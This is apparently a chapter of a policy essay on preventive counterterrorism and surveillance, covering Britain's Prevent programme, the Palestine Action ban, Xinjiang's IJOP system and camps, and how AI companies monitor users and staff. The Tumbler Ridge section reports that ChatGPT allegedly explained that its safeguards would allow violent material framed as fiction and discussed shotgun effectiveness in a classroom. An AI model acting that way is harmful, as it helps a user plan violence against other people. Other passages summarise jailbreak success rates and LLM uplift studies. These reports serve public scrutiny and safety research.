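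Tools for predicting ordinary violence have had much more testing. In a 2012 paper in the *British Medical Journal*, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined results from 73 samples containing 24,827 people. Of those rated moderate or high risk, 41 per cent went on to commit violence. Of those rated low risk, 91 per cent did not. The tools were therefore much better at identifying people who would not become violent than people who would. Most of the samples came from prisons and psychiatric services, where violence is fairly common. Terrorism is much rarer among schoolchildren, so a tool of the same quality would produce a far larger share of false alarms when looking for terrorists among them.

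In November 2025, an independent commission on counterterrorism law reported "no evidence that radicalisation is a predictor" of who will become a terrorist, according to GB News' *Prevent counter-terrorism programme 'failing to keep Britain safe', damning reports says*. In April 2026, the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee found that Britain lacked the data to understand how radicalisation happens or how best to intervene, according to the criminal justice writer Russell Webster.

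Officials can reply that the framework helps trained staff organise their judgement, and that they can offer help without an accurate forecast. A lonely boy may benefit from a mentor even if he was never going to hurt anyone. The National Audit Office found evidence that the programme helps the people it supports, but could not say whether Prevent reduces terrorism. The campaign group Prevent Watch, in *National Audit Office finds no evidence that Prevent is effective* (2026), stresses the audit office's finding that the Home Office has done little to evaluate Channel.

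Better research could settle only part of this. A fair test would compare similar people with and without a mentor and follow them for years, since Ali killed seven years after his referral. But attacks are so rare that a trial with several thousand people in each group might end without one.

### Whether referrals silence people

Since 2011 Prevent has covered non-violent extremism as well as violence. Extremism is not a crime in Britain, so people can come to the attention of the police for lawful opinions. In January 2020 the *Guardian* revealed that counterterrorism police in south-east England had included Extinction Rebellion, a non-violent climate group, in a guide to extremist ideologies. The police withdrew the guide and called the listing a mistake. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled that part of the government's guidance on campus speakers was unlawful because it did not give universities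 a balanced account of their duty to protect free speech.

The evidence on whether people censor themselves is mixed. A 2017 study by Joel Busher and colleagues, based on a survey and interviews with staff in English schools and colleges, found little sign that the Prevent duty had stopped classroom discussion. However, more than half of the staff surveyed thought it made Muslim students feel more stigmatised. Staff may not know what their students leave unsaid. In a National Union of Students survey of 578 Muslim students, about a third said Prevent had affected them, and many of them said they felt unable to express their views. Students with bad experiences were probably more likely to answer, so the true share may be lower. More universities now report cancelling events because of extremist views, according to Times Higher Education's *Rise in right-wing extremism drives up counter-terror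 referrals* (2026).

Anderson cites a 2020 survey suggesting that British Muslims do not generally reject the programme. Most had never heard of it, and 80 per cent gave it full or qualified support after a neutral explanation. Anderson also finds it hard to reconcile the referral figures with claims that officials target Muslims, though the figures cannot fully disprove those claims because they record the type of concern rather than religion. Anderson accepts that mistrust, justified or not, can discourage free expression.

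People who approve of Prevent in general may still be unwilling to report a brother or a son. In 2017, Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in British communities about what they would do if someone close to them became involved in violent extremism. Many saw the police as a last resort and worried about what would happen to the person they reported. Friends and family made only 2 per cent of referrals in 2023–24, which is consistent with these findings. If fear of the police keeps relatives silent, Prevent won't hear from the people most likely to notice a change in someone who has left school. The Home Office has tried to reassure them by publishing more data and letting journalists and academics watch simulated Channel panels.

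### The ban on Palestine Action

Banning an organisation is a more coercive form of prevention because it criminalises membership and support, even by people who have never damaged anything. Palestine Action, a protest group founded in 2020, broke into factories and offices that it linked to Israel's armed forces and damaged equipment there. In June 2025 its members entered the air base at Brize Norton and sprayed red paint on two military planes. The following month the home secretary, Yvette Cooper, banned the group as a terrorist organisation (Liberty, *Breaking down the Court of Appeal judgment on Palestine Action's proscription*, 2026).

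The Terrorism Act 2000 allowed the ban because its definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property for a political cause, if the aim is to influence a government or intimidate the public. Cooper cited earlier attacks on defence companies' sites in Glasgow, Kent and Bristol. Belonging to the group or inviting support for it now carries a maximum sentence of 14 years. Laws against burglary and criminal damage already covered the break-in, so the ban mattered most for supporters who had committed neither offence.

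Thousands of supporters then tested the law by holding up placards, and the police arrested them. Britain recorded 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before, according to the Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026). If other terrorism arrests stayed near their usual 240 a year, roughly 3,600 of the total concerned Palestine Action.

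In February 2026 the High Court ruled the ban on Palestine Action unlawful, finding that Cooper had broken the government's own policy on banning groups and that the ban unlawfully restricted freedom of expression and assembly, according to Global Sanctions' *UK Court of Appeal says decision to proscribe Palestine Action* (2026). The judges left the ban in place during the government's appeal, but the Metropolitan Police stopped arresting people simply for showing support, according to Newswav's *Home Office allowed to appeal against decision*.

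On 15 June 2026 the Court of Appeal reversed the High Court's decision and upheld the ban on Palestine Action. The five judges acknowledged that many law-abiding people supported the group and that some of its protests were peaceful, but found that it "overtly promotes unlawful violence amounting to terrorism" and that the High Court had allowed the home secretary too little discretion, according to AEJ UK's *Appeal court rules ban on Palestine Action is lawful* (2026). Huda Ammori, the co-founder who brought the case, promised to take it to the Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights, according to Williamson's *Palestine Action Ban Ruled Lawful by Court of Appeal* (2026).

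The government can reasonably argue that a group which plans break-ins at military sites is more than a protest movement. But the ban also made peaceful statements of support terrorism offences, on a far larger scale than any plot had required. The independent commission had proposed a narrower law before either ruling. Damage to property would count as terrorism only if it seriously endangered such things as life or national security, and ministers would have to review each ban every five years (Haynes, 2025, *UK's Prevent counter-terrorism strategy 'is no longer keeping the country safe'*). Most vandalism would fall outside that definition, but putting paint in a military aircraft's engine might still count as terrorism.

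## Xinjiang and repression justified as counterterrorism

From 2017, the Chinese government detained roughly a million people without trial in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, and described this as a way to prevent terrorism. The detainees were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people who speak a Turkic language, and members of smaller Muslim groups such as the Kazakhs. People whom the police marked as potential extremists had no chance to challenge the government in open court, as Palestine Action's co-founder did in Britain, with a win that lasted a few months.

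### From the 2014 attacks to the camps

In July 2009 ethnic riots in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed 197 people by the official count. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in Kunming, in south-west China, and in May bombers killed 39 at a street market in Urumqi. The government blamed Uyghur separatists and began a "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism". Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cautions that outsiders can rarely check official accounts of violence in Xinjiang, and that some incidents may have grown out of local or personal grievances.

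From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit people at home. In October 2016 they began requiring officials to stay regularly with Muslim families, and Human Rights Watch found no evidence that a family could refuse. By then Chen Quanguo had become the region's Communist Party secretary, and he built a dense network of small street-corner police stations, as he had in his previous post in Tibet. The police collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from residents aged 12 to 65. Some checkpoints had machines that secretly recorded the identifying numbers of passing phones.

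In the spring of 2017 officials began sending large numbers of people to guarded camps, which they later called vocational training centres. Detainees had to study Mandarin and party doctrine and renounce religious "extremism".

A state-owned military contractor built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) to combine data from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries, and to link the data to people's identity numbers. It is probably the closest existing system to Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, but it lacks the outside checks on officers that he included.

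### What the police app recorded

Officials used a phone app to send information to the IJOP and receive instructions from it. Human Rights Watch obtained a version from November 2017 and hired a Berlin security company to reverse engineer it. The researchers learned what officials had to record, but they could not log in, so they did not learn how many people the system flagged.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention. Some had a plausible connection with violence, such as relatives of suicide bombers. Others had collected money for a mosque "with enthusiasm", had more children than the law allowed, had given up using a smartphone or seldom used their front door. One category covered people who did not take part in party-organised activities. Officials also had to note whether someone used any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp and Skype.

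Other alerts came from the IJOP itself, which sent officers to investigate anything that looked irregular.

| What triggered an alert | What the officer had to find out |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the registered owner bought petrol for a car | Whether the driver had borrowed, hired or bought the car |
| A household used an unusual amount of electricity | Whether it had new appliances, was renovating, farmed, or owned welding tools |
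| An identity card stopped appearing in the records | Whether its owner was at school, in hospital, abroad or already in detention |
| A relative got a new phone number | Why the relative had changed it |
| Someone stayed abroad "for too long" | Where they had gone, why, and whom they knew there |

The officer then had to decide whether the person was suspicious enough for the police to investigate further. The word "terrorism" appeared on only one of the app's pages, a form about the contents of people's phones.

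When a checkpoint recognised someone on a list, the app could display an instruction for officers to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately. A former detainee whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an orange alarm at a shopping centre about a week after his release. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should avoid public places. The identity cards of another former detainee's relatives also began to trigger alarms. In a third family, police found WhatsApp on the husband's phone. He said the phone had come with it, and his wife sent him a receipt, but the police soon took him to a camp.

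According to an IJOP bulletin leaked to journalists in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or nearly two in three, to the camps and put another 706 in criminal detention. In Britain, fewer than one in five referrals to Prevent lead to an offer of support from a panel, and the person can decline it.

A false positive therefore had far worse consequences in Xinjiang, although the method was crude. Much of the IJOP seemed to consist of simple rules such as "if the driver is not the owner, investigate".

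The app also scored officials on their work. Officials had reason to fear being lenient, because the authorities also detained colleagues they considered disloyal. The authorities told them in official documents that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

### How many people the government detained

China has never published the number of people held in the camps. In 2018 the group Chinese Human Rights Defenders interviewed eight Uyghurs from different villages in Kashgar, a prefecture in southern Xinjiang, and asked each how many neighbours had disappeared into the camps. The answers averaged about one villager in ten. At that rate, roughly a million people from rural Xinjiang would have been detained.

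The researcher Adrian Zenz reached a similar figure in the same year using a different method. An exile television station had obtained what it said was an official table showing about 892,000 detainees in 68 counties. Zenz added an estimate for the places missing from the table and arrived at just over a million. Nobody outside the government could confirm that the table was genuine.

Better evidence came in 2022, when a hacker gave researchers police files from Konasheher, a county in Kashgar. The files showed that the authorities had held more than 12 per cent of the county's adults in camps or prisons in 2017 and 2018. At the same rate, they would have held more than 1.2 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims across Xinjiang.

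The interviews and police files came from Kashgar, where repression was especially severe, so extrapolating from them to the whole region may overstate the total. But three methods with different weaknesses produced similar estimates, and New Lines Institute's *The Evolution of China’s ‘Preventive Counterterrorism’ in Xinjiang* also puts the number detained since 2016 at over a million.

### China's defence and the UN assessment

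Beijing defends its policy as "preventive counterterrorism", saying that it detects early signs of radicalisation and educates people before they attack anyone. Prevent has a similar stated purpose, but people in Xinjiang could not refuse the education.

In March 2019 the Chinese government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. If it also put a million people in camps, it detained about 77 people for each arrest, even if every arrest was justified. Bostrom expected the public to accept the imprisonment of a hundred innocent people for every plotter only after several great cities had been destroyed. On these figures, China came close to that ratio in response to attacks with knives and home-made bombs.

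Officials also claimed success, saying in December 2019 that Xinjiang had gone three years without a terrorist attack, although a local government had reported a knife attack that killed five people in Pishan in February 2017. Violence probably fell, since detaining a tenth of the adults in some places would catch some would-be attackers. But it had apparently begun to fall before the camps opened, and no independent investigator could find out how many plots the detentions stopped.

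The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Michelle Bachelet, asked for unrestricted access to Xinjiang in September 2018 and had made no progress three years later, according to ISHR's *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*. Her office, OHCHR (2022), published its assessment on 31 August 2022. Its staff studied Chinese laws, official documents and satellite images, and interviewed 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in the facilities. They could not confirm how many people were detained in total, but concluded that the government had detained people arbitrarily on a large scale, at least from 2017 to 2019, and that this might amount to crimes against humanity.

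The assessment also found reports of torture and sexual violence credible, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UN report finds it ‘reasonable to conclude’ forced labour present in Xinjiang* (2022). The assessment criticised Chinese law for defining terrorism and extremism so vaguely that officials could punish ordinary religious practice. Regional rules treated "abnormal" beards and some Muslim baby names as signs of extremism. China rejected the findings as disinformation, and that October the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 not to debate them.

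In December 2019 the regional governor said that everyone in the camps had "graduated". Some people went home, but others went to prison. Official statistics show that prosecutors in Xinjiang charged more than 540,000 people between 2017 and 2021, though this includes people accused of ordinary crimes. Chen left at the end of 2021. In August 2024 the UN human rights office said that many of the laws and policies it had criticised remained in place. In February 2025 Thailand sent 40 Uyghurs back to China against the UN's advice, after detaining them for more than ten years. Outsiders cannot reliably say how many people the government was still holding in 2025 or 2026, because they do not have free access to the region's prisons.

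### Why the repression escalated in 2017

The political scientists Sheena Chestnut Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici argue in "Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression" (2020) that fear of foreign militants helped cause the change. They use "preventive repression" to mean acting against people who have not yet done anything, to stop them from becoming a threat. Chinese officials often compared extremism to a virus and spoke of treating people before they showed symptoms.

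China had long claimed that Uyghur separatists had help from abroad. Greitens, Lee and Yazici think this began to look like a practical danger between 2014 and 2016. Uyghurs were fighting in Syria, and a few had joined militants in Indonesia. In August 2016 a suicide bomber attacked the Chinese embassy in Kyrgyzstan, and the Kyrgyz government blamed Uyghur militants with links to Syria. China's leaders feared that fighters, or their ideas, would reach Xinjiang through families and friends.

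The police app fits this argument well. Officers had to investigate people who had returned from abroad, had relatives there or used foreign messaging services. Speeches leaked to the *New York Times* add some support. In 2014 President Xi Jinping warned officials in private that Uyghurs trained in Syria and Afghanistan might attack Xinjiang at any time. But mass detention began three years later, so the fear alone doesn't explain the timing.

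It explains even less about why officials recorded how many children people had. A policy of assimilation explains that better. Since about 2011, some influential Chinese scholars had urged the government to merge minorities into a single national identity, and under Xi the party moved in that direction. A camp that taught Mandarin and discouraged prayer served this aim whether or not its inmates had any connection to a militant group. *Counterterrorism or Cultural Genocide?* (2020), a critique of the three scholars' article, warns that the name researchers give to the policy affects which facts they treat as important. Researchers who call it counterterrorism may see the limits on births as an excess, when limiting births may have been part of the officials' purpose.

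Greitens, Lee and Yazici present foreign militancy as one cause among several, so evidence of assimilation doesn't refute their argument, but it does make the government's own explanation harder to believe.

Chen's arrival fits the timing best. He advertised around 100,000 security jobs in about a year, and the street-corner police stations were his method. But he had run Tibet for five years without detaining people on a similar scale, and local officials in Xinjiang had tried smaller re-education schemes before he came. He is more likely to have decided how fast and thoroughly officials carried out the policy than to have devised it.

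The government publicly justified its repression in Xinjiang by citing earlier unrest. The riots of 2009 led to more police and cameras, and the bombings of 2014 led to the Strike Hard Campaign. But mass detention did not begin in 2014, when the attacks were at their worst, which suggests that unrest was not the main cause.

Xinjiang's surveillance was expensive, even though cheaper technology had made it easier to follow millions of people. By Zenz's count, the region's security spending nearly doubled in 2017, to about 58 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion). The IJOP relied on officials to go door to door asking questions and type in the answers, and one official complained that colleagues' eyes were red with tiredness. Human Rights Watch wondered how long the authorities could sustain this work without automating more of it. Current AI could do much of it, so the next government to try something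 similar might need far fewer people.

Fear of another state's retaliation played no visible part in China's repression in Xinjiang. Nobody had threatened to punish China for attacks by Uyghurs, and several Western governments later imposed sanctions over the repression.

### Facial recognition and protest in the rest of China

Police elsewhere in China have also bought surveillance technology in response to unrest, most of which had nothing to do with terrorism. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats reported in the news between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. They identified about 28,000 contracts, out of almost three million, in which police and other security agencies bought from makers of facial recognition software. One city's police force ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

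When a prefecture's unrest rose by one standard deviation, its purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. This means about 18 extra incidents were followed by roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that the police were reacting to it.

A booming city might have both more protests and more money for software, so Beraja and colleagues also looked at unrest they could predict from the weather combined with whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. A thunderstorm can keep protesters at home but doesn't itself give the police a reason to buy cameras. This method gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. However, it involves splitting the data at random, and when the researchers repeated it with 100 different random splits, the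 median was 0.24, which is probably the safer estimate.

They then tested whether the purchases reduced unrest. Weather that usually encouraged unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition. Similar software in banks, hospitals and schools made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to reflect only the wealth of the places that bought it. Apart from dampening the effect of weather, a larger stock of police software had only a weak effect on unrest, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. Their figures also depend on news reports, so if tighter control discouraged journalists as well as protesters, some of the apparent calm would be unrest that went unreported.

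Police forces that bought more of the software later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. Within two years of a first contract that followed unrest, a supplier had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half, and it became three times as likely to start exporting. One government's fear of protest can therefore make surveillance software better and easier for other governments to buy.

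Xinjiang contributes little to these results. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's regional government signed almost 40 per cent of the region's police contracts. The study is therefore mostly about ordinary grievances in cities elsewhere in China. It gives good evidence that officials there treat protest as a security problem, whether or not it is violent.

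### Opinion, identity and the courts

The fifth premise of the argument about AI is that watching for attackers turns into watching radical opinion and lawful dissent. Xinjiang is the most extreme recent example, but identity mattered there from the beginning, and at least as much as opinion. When parcel bombs killed at least seven people in the southern region of Guangxi in 2015, officials treated the attack as an ordinary crime. According to Human Rights Watch, state media usually attribute violence by Han Chinese, the ethnic majority, to personal grievance or anger at society. Similar acts by Uyghurs were more likely to be treated as terrorism and to bring suspicion on Uyghurs as a whole.

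Most of the app's criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity, and the IJOP collected data on everyone in Xinjiang, including its millions of Han residents. But the people in the camps were overwhelmingly Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Removing ethnicity from the list of warning signs would have done little to protect them, because officials decided whom to visit, whose explanation to believe and whom to detain.

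China's political system removed the obstacles such a policy would meet elsewhere. The party controls the courts and the press, and the police answer only to it. Detainees had no right to a lawyer. The leaks from Xinjiang embarrassed the government abroad, but no judge or opposition party at home could use them to stop the policy, whereas American courts and Congress had acted on Snowden's leak.

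Weak courts cannot fully explain the repression in Xinjiang, since Han Chinese live under the same courts and the party had ruled the region for almost 70 years before it built the camps. Strong courts don't always prevent such repression either. In 1942 the United States began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, because it feared spies and saboteurs. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld their removal from their homes. The last camp closed in 1946, and in 1988 Congress apologised and paid each survivor $20,000.

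## Monitoring the users, staff and critics of AI companies

In Xinjiang, officials went from door to door asking about petrol, electricity and relatives abroad. People who use AI chatbots volunteer more intimate information to the companies that run them. These companies already search conversations for signs of violence and report some users to the police. They also watch their own employees, mainly because they fear foreign spies. Since late 2025, they have also had reason to fear a few violent opponents.

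### What AI lets one person do

The evidence that AI helps beginners in biology is strong for computer work and weaker for laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of security-related biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices who could use language models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

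*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a harder test, in which 153 people with minimal experience spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that resembled the steps for recovering a virus from its genetic material. Those with AI got further through some procedures than those without it, but the two groups' overall success rates did not differ significantly. Many readers concluded that the real barrier was manual skill and that chatbots could not supply it.

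Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found a different explanation in the participants' notebooks. On one task, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21 per cent) succeeded at the bench. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method, so the success rate among people who were properly prepared could be as high as 41 per cent. The models' bad advice was part of the problem, and models released in 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

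Some biosecurity researchers never thought inexperience offered much protection. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who, working alone, carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. But one success with explosives is weak evidence about viruses, and Aum Shinrikyo failed with anthrax despite having money and laboratories.

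Security services are preparing for AI threats. In October 2026 the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, warned that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). He also said that terrorists were already using AI to improve their ability to attack, and announced a new AI Threat Assessment Centre (Khanna, *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, 2026).

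AI removes more of the difficulty from hacking than from biological attacks, because hacking needs no laboratory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes a test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The need for materials and equipment, which Kapoor and Narayanan point out, therefore protects the public much better from novice biologists than from novice hackers.

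### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the limits of guarding a model

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before release by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

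| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57 points from one model to the next. The cuts reduced that gain by less than ten points, or about a sixth. A model that is good at general programming will be fairly good at hacking even if its developer removes the obvious hacking lessons.

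Moonshot said it wanted to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, a more modest aim than preventing misuse (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*). By its own figures it succeeded, because the released version scored below DeepSeek's model and the version with its full hacking ability would have scored above it. But a rule like this lets every developer match the least careful one, so a single reckless release raises the limit for all.

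The weights became public on 4 November 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that a closed model had reached the same general level only 64 days earlier. Several other leading open models were two to six months behind when they came out. These figures measure overall ability, so the delay for hacking may be different.

Nobody can recall the model's files now. Users can retrain an open-weight model to stop it from refusing requests, and no company sees what they ask when they run it on their own machines. The safeguards may be weak even before retraining. When British and American government institutes tested the earlier Kimi K3, its safeguards did not block offensive hacking, according to The Decoder.

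K3.1 Pro is still far too large for a home computer. It has about 3 trillion parameters, and storing each in half a byte would take 1.5 terabytes of memory. Most people would have to rent servers, which gives governments another place to check identities. But smaller models keep improving, for the reasons Toner gives, so people will eventually be able to run a model of any given ability without renting a server.

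### How companies read conversations

When people use a model on a company's own servers, the company can watch for misuse. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it used software to look for users who seemed to be planning to hurt others, and sent their conversations to a small team of trained reviewers who could ban the account. If the reviewers thought there was an imminent threat of serious physical harm to someone else, the company might tell the police. At that time OpenAI did not report people who were at risk of harming only themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

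The automated stage monitors everyone who uses the service, while human review is closer to watching named suspects. Human review is affordable even on an enormous scale. If a service has a billion weekly users and the software flags one in 10,000, reviewers must look at 100,000 accounts a week. At ten minutes each, this would take about 420 full-time staff.

A company can also block dangerous answers without reporting anyone. In early 2025 Anthropic described filters that do this, which it calls constitutional classifiers. They check every request and response for subjects such as chemical weapons, but need not create a record of the user. In Anthropic's tests, the filters cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, while refusals of harmless requests rose by less than half a percentage point. Running the model with the filters took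 about 24 per cent more computing power.

Companies have added identity checks for some sensitive uses. Since April 2025 OpenAI has asked organisations that want certain advanced models through its programming interface to verify themselves with a government ID. In February 2026 it began a similar scheme for security professionals who need help with work that looks like hacking. This vetting lets a company grant a hospital's security team a request that it would refuse from a stranger. But it also burdens legitimate researchers who lack the right documents, and a hacker can avoid it by downloading an open model.

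### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then committed suicide. Five of the victims were pupils at the town's secondary school, according to The Canadian Press' *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI's scanning systems flagged the ChatGPT account of the shooter, Van Rootselaar, in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and the company banned it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The conversations involved scenarios of gun violence. About a dozen employees knew, and some wanted to call the police, according to *Danger Was Flagged, but Not Reported*. OpenAI decided against calling them because it had not identified "credible or imminent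 planning", Global News reports.

Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI found it only after the police published the shooter's name, according to *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026). The company contacted the police after the attack.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI to Ottawa two weeks after the shooting and demanded stronger safety measures. In a letter to the government, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the company had loosened its rules for reporting users several months before. The new rules allowed for the possibility that someone planning violence would not mention a target, a weapon or a date. O'Leary said OpenAI would have reported the June account under these rules. The company also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

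Solomon also met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether to involve the police, according to CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa. The clinic argues that restricting access to chatbots would not fix the main problem, which is that companies have no rule on what to do when they detect alarming behaviour.

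In September, the journalist Mark Follman published what the magazine *Mother Jones* said were the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing how it had obtained them. ChatGPT allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and explained that its safeguards would allow violent material presented as fiction (The Canadian Press, *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, 2026). A later report alleges that it also gave advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories (summarised in Joveski, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). OpenAI faces several lawsuits.

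If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI's failure to call the police was only part of the problem. The company had banned a user for violent conversations, but the same person kept getting help from its product through another account. Better filters and a ban that worked would have controlled the tool without requiring OpenAI to report anyone.

It is uncertain what a report would have achieved. Police said after the shooting that officers had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns, and had once seized guns that they later returned to their lawful owner. As with the Southport attacker, there had been several earlier warnings. But a record of repeated fantasies about shootings might have led officers to ask again about guns in the house, a question the earlier visits had apparently not settled.

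### When to tell the police

No privacy law required OpenAI to stay silent. American law on stored messages lets a company disclose them if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, and Canadian privacy law has a similar exception for emergencies. The harder question is whether companies should have a duty to warn.

The best-known precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 case in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. The patient had told a psychologist that he wanted to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. Unlike a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask questions, a reviewer at an AI company sees text from a stranger, who may be a novelist or a teenager trying to be shocking.

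Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and two of the account holders will later attack someone. Under a strict rule for reporting users to the police, the company might report 50 and miss both attackers. Under a looser rule, it might report 2,000, including one attacker. If the police spent five hours on each of those 2,000 reports, they would need about six officers for a year, which is a small effort to prevent a massacre. The more serious concern is harm to the other 1,999 people, which depends on what the police do. Checking whether someone owns a gun and then deleting the report does little harm, but sending armed officers to the home of a frightened or mentally ill person may do a great deal.

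Privacy advocates also worry about users who are never reported. Many users tell chatbots about grief, illness and anger that they have told nobody else, partly because they believe no human will read it. Some would stop if they thought a message sent on a bad evening might lead to a police visit. Troubled but harmless people are the most likely to stop, since a careful plotter would use an open model or say nothing.

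On balance, the case for warning the police is strong when reviewers find repeated interest in real violence together with access to weapons or a likely target, but much weaker when they find only violent language. Independent assessors, as Canada and OpenAI discussed, could apply this standard more consistently than a company that fears bad publicity. But using them would let people chosen by the state read private conversations, so they should see only the cases that reviewers have already found serious.

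In the United States, a law that required scanning might also violate the Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. The ban does not normally apply when a company inspects its own service, but it can apply if the government requires the inspection. For this reason, the law on child abuse images requires companies to report what they find but does not require them to look. Under a similar law on threats of violence, a company could avoid its duty to report by scanning less.

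### Watching the staff

AI companies watch their employees mainly because they fear Chinese espionage. In June 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI were among the companies checking staff and recruits more closely for this reason. A year later it described fingerprint scanners at OpenAI's offices, computers kept offline, and a rule that staff could discuss one secret model only with colleagues admitted to the project.

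AI companies had good reason to monitor their staff for spying. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Prosecutors said a colleague had scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to hide that Ding was in China.

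Some of the new safeguards do not depend on judging anyone's character. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required two people to authorise access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave its network. If the weights take up 1,500 gigabytes and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave unnoticed, a thief would need 150 days to copy them. Like the two-person rules for nuclear weapons, these measures offer some protection even when vetting misses someone. However, Anthropic said that this level of security was not meant to stop sophisticated insiders.

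The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies to help American developers protect their work from hackers and insider threats. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 cut off foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, using nationality as a crude substitute for vetting.

Monitoring for spies can also catch employees who want to warn the public. In September 2025, California enacted a law that protects certain employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to some managers. Employees who go to a newspaper have much less protection.

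The most direct conflict over surveillance was about how the models themselves could be used. In early 2026 the US Defense Department insisted on being able to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it had no intention of conducting illegal surveillance, but this was a weak assurance because the law lets agencies buy a great deal of data about Americans. It then punished Anthropic for refusing by labelling it a supply chain risk, a designation meant mainly for firms that might serve a foreign enemy. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, while an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand as the litigation continued.

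### Threats, blockades and lawful campaigners

In November 2025 OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside their offices. According to *Wired*, the company had information that someone previously associated with Stop AI, a group that blockades AI companies, had expressed interest in hurting OpenAI staff. Stop AI said it was committed to non-violence and had itself alerted the police.

The violence became more serious in April 2026. Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco, and police arrested a 20-year-old suspect soon after outside OpenAI's headquarters. That month someone also fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Nobody was hurt in either attack.

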